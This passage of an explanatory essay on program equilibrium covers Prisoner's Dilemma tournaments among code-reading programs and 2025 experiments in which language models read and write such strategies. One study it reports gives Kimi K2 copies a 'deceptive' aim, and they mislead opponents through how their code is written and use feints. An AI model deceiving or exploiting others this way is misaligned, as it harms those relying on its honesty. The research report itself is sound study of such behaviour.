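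The table also omits the usual regress, in which two conditional cooperators that test each other before acting never finish. Philipps arranges rules in levels, as Howard does, which would prevent circular tests. But two conditional cooperators are at the same level, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their definition, as they do for two players who use "match". The 2 in the table therefore depends on the programs having some way to settle on cooperation, such as comparing texts or searching for proofs.

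Danielson's tournament also included Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In one of Philipps's examples, two farmers must reinforce a dike before a storm. Each would prefer the other to do the work, but if neither does, both lose their fields. The successful rule, which Philipps calls the bully, defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. The same rule would be irrational in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Philipps therefore finds fewer ways to be both moral and rational in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

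### Twenty-one programs that could read each other

In 2013, AlexMennen, a member of the online forum LessWrong, held a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Each participant wrote a function in the programming language Scheme that took the opponent's source code as input. The function could run that code, but it had to contain a quine to use its own source code. Each function played every other once and had ten seconds to answer.

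Cooperating and defecting earned the usual payoffs. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if it had faced a defector. Failing to answer was therefore never better than defecting. The program with the most points won half a bitcoin.

As *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports, the three highest-scoring of the 21 programs ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected with a probability of 80%. However, a single round between random players says little. Three entries always cooperated, and although they were identical in behaviour, they scored 24, 28 and 26. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times, which changed the order:

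| Author | What the program did | Points in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated with "always cooperate", otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | defected against everyone | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | defected with a probability of 80% | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | ran the opponent under a time limit | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | tossed a coin | 36 | 32.48 |
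| rpglover64 | tossed a coin | 38 | 32.03 |

The two best programs in the reruns read their opponents' code but almost always defected. selbram meant to write a conditional cooperator that would copy any opponent that also simulated its opponents, and expected many more programs of that kind. Without them, selbram's program defected every time. It scored 34 points in the tournament, 3 from each of the seven opponents that cooperated with it and 1 from each of the other thirteen. Most of those seven would also have cooperated with a program that simply always defects.

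Quinn's program did even better, although it gave up a point against each of the three unconditional cooperators. The payoffs imply that, on average, about seven of the other 17 programs cooperated with it and about five with selbram's. The likely reason is that a popular way to judge opponents was by how they treated "always cooperate". Quinn's program passed this test and then defected. An opponent can do this whenever a program judges it by its behaviour towards a third party.

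Participants rarely used the methods that the theory recommends. Those who wanted to predict an opponent mostly ran its code instead of looking for a proof. A program that nshepperd based on PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code itself, and it finished with 25 points. Text inspection was often crude. For example, the program in last place cooperated with opponents whose code contained the word "quine".

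The rules also prevented the simplest cooperative equilibrium. Participants could enter only one program each and couldn't copy one another's code, and programs didn't play against themselves. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with copies of itself, would therefore have defected in every match. The tournament does show how rarely strangers write compatible programs, but it doesn't show that two players with compatible programs fail to cooperate.

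On average, the programs earned about 1.47 points per match, slightly less than the 1.5 expected if both players tossed coins. By contrast, the simulated populations that Duclaux and colleagues studied all reached full cooperation when programs could read each other. Those populations contained only eight programs, which the researchers had chosen, and none of them crashed or stalled. Poor strategies also disappeared as the populations evolved, whereas the forum's programs met only once.

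The prize also made the contest differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cares only about their own payoff has no reason to lower an opponent's score, but a player competing to be the single winner does. Quinn explained that the nine-second wait was meant to make opponents run out of time if they simulated the program more than once. Opponents who ran out of time lost a point, though Quinn gained none.

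### A tournament in which programs could only run each other

The following year's tournament used a different base game, the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for exactly 100 rounds. According to *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, programs could run the opponent on any imagined history of play and observe its move, but they could no longer read its code. They were written in Haskell and had five seconds per round. Mutual cooperation now gave each player 3 points per round and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player nothing.

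A commenter objected that this was not a program equilibrium game, because running a program reveals much less than reading it and programs can't form cliques by comparing texts. The organiser agreed that the name was wrong. Simulation nevertheless solves a problem that arises when both players know which round is the last. Tit for tat scores 297 and its opponent 302 if the opponent also plays tit for tat but defects in the final round. If both players expect this, each wants to defect a round earlier, and by backward induction they should defect from the start.

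One contestant described a way to prevent this. The program defects if either player has ever defected. In round 98, it also simulates what the opponent would do in the last two rounds if both cooperated until then, and defects from round 98 on if the simulated opponent defects in either round. An opponent that plans to defect at the end therefore loses the cooperation of the last three rounds. Defecting in round 98 doesn't help either, because it gains 2 points immediately and loses at least 4 in the next two rounds. Two copies of this program are in equilibrium and cooperate throughout. Their simulations end because the program simulates only in round 98 and only looks at later rounds.

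Eleven programs took part. In each round-robin stage, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the organiser repeated the whole tournament 1,000 times. In 963 of these repetitions, the same three programs reached the final, cooperated with each other in every round and tied. All three used simulation to check whether the opponent would punish a defection. In another 32, a fourth program won by defecting just before the end.

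Here, unlike in 2013, independently written programs reached stable cooperation, largely because the game was repeated and a program could respond to its opponent's earlier moves without understanding its code. The programmer of one of the two entries that shared first place thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well against the same opponents.

A test before the tournament showed how much simulation depends on how programs are stopped. A participant's program, TrollBot, ran its opponent against a third program and then did the opposite of what the opponent had done. TrollBot beat one of the organiser's sample programs by 500 points to 0, which puzzled the participants because both programs should have run out of time and cooperated. They traced the result to a software fault that confused a simulation's time limit with that of another simulation inside it.

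### Can language models read strategies?

Many participants in 2013 struggled with Scheme, so some entered simple programs. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write and explain code, so they allow experiments with more capable authors. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether these models understand strategies from their code.

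The test uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library of Python programs. A model reads the code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the correct answers by running the strategies. To prevent models from relying on descriptive names such as "tit for tat", they removed comments and class names in a second version, and in a third they replaced every name with meaningless characters. These are some of the percentages of correct predictions:

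| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The models therefore relied mostly on the logic of the code. They did much better when they reasoned before answering, and made more mistakes with the 85 strategies that use random numbers.

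The 12% error rate is within the limit from the earlier calculation with noisy signals, where conditional cooperation was stable as long as no more than a third of the signals were wrong, but errors may be more common in a program game. The strategies in the test respond only to past moves, and their opponent is always the same. A player in a program game has to predict how the opponent will treat the player's own program, and that treatment may depend on what the opponent predicts. The opponent may also gain from being misread, whereas nobody wrote the library's strategies to deceive a reader. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do.

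### Programs written by language models

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, write programs against each other. Each copy first described a strategy in words and then wrote it in Python. The two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the 2014 tournament. Each copy then received its opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program. A run consisted of ten such cycles, and the researchers made ten runs for each pairing.

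The instructions gave each copy one of three aims. One type maximised its payoff. A cooperative type maximised its payoff without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a deceptive type could mislead the opponent, even through the way its code was written. The researchers repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Each coin is worth a point to whoever takes it, but a player loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

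All three types generally earned the most against the cooperative type, which the other two exploited only moderately. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. By its labels, cooperative authors mostly defended themselves against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it, while deceptive authors tried to exploit their opponents most often and were almost the only ones to use feints. Its input also included the authors' descriptions of their strategies, so the labels may partly reflect what the authors intended rather than what their programs did.

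The most informative result for the theory is how the programs used their opponents' code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced where the code went inside each program and whether it affected the program's decisions. Programs used it most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler, and many turned into versions of tit for tat. Yet from the second cycle on, GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of strategies to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The language models continued to respond to each other's code between games, but the programs they wrote increasingly ignored it during play.

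Two programs that play tit for tat are not in equilibrium over exactly ten rounds. They earn 30 points each, but a player who switches to a program that defects only in the last round earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Only code-reading, which the authors abandoned, could have made cooperation an equilibrium, because a program that reads its opponent's code could refuse to cooperate with one that defects at the end.

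Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner nevertheless describe the results as approximate program equilibria. They base this on replicator dynamics applied to the average payoffs of the three types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations of authors were stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. But this stability means only that authors with the other two sets of instructions would not do better. A program equilibrium requires that no other program would do better, which the experiment doesn't test.

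With only one model as author and ten runs per pairing, we can't tell whether other models would behave the same way. Tit for tat is also so well known that Kimi K2 may have reproduced it from its training data instead of discovering that it works. The Coin Game has no equally famous strategy, and the programs written for it grew more complex over the cycles. For example, one deceptive author wrote a program that simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing its own move.

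Learners other than language models have also had trouble with program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment by Adrian Hutter in which transparent players that learned by trial and error did not end up cooperating.

### Language models that interpret the opponent's program

In machine learning, players that learn together usually store their strategies as neural networks with millions of numbers, which other players can't interpret. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have players write their strategies as programs instead, and use a language model to work out what the opponent's program does and write a reply to it.

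The method improves one player's program at a time while the other's stays fixed. The language model writes a program in response, the two programs play, and automatic tests check that the code runs. The model then receives written feedback on the payoffs and errors and revises its program. This approach doesn't require a proof, and it should cope with differences in wording that would make a comparison of texts fail. However, the model may misinterpret the other program, since Rice's theorem rules out a general method of interpreting programs that is always right.

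Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several simple coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a task in which players cooperate on a grid. These are easier tests of the theory than the Prisoner's Dilemma because, when the players' interests agree, a good reply to the opponent's current program usually helps both of them. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to "always cooperate" is to defect, so improving one program at a time can destroy cooperation.

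It can also create cooperation, depending on how the model chooses between equally good replies. Suppose that player 1 has submitted "always defect". Player 2 gets 1 by submitting any program that defects against it, including "always defect" and CliqueBot. If player 2 chooses CliqueBot, player 1's best reply is to submit the same text, and both then get 2. If player 2 chooses "always defect", player 1 has no reason to change, and the players can remain at mutual defection indefinitely.
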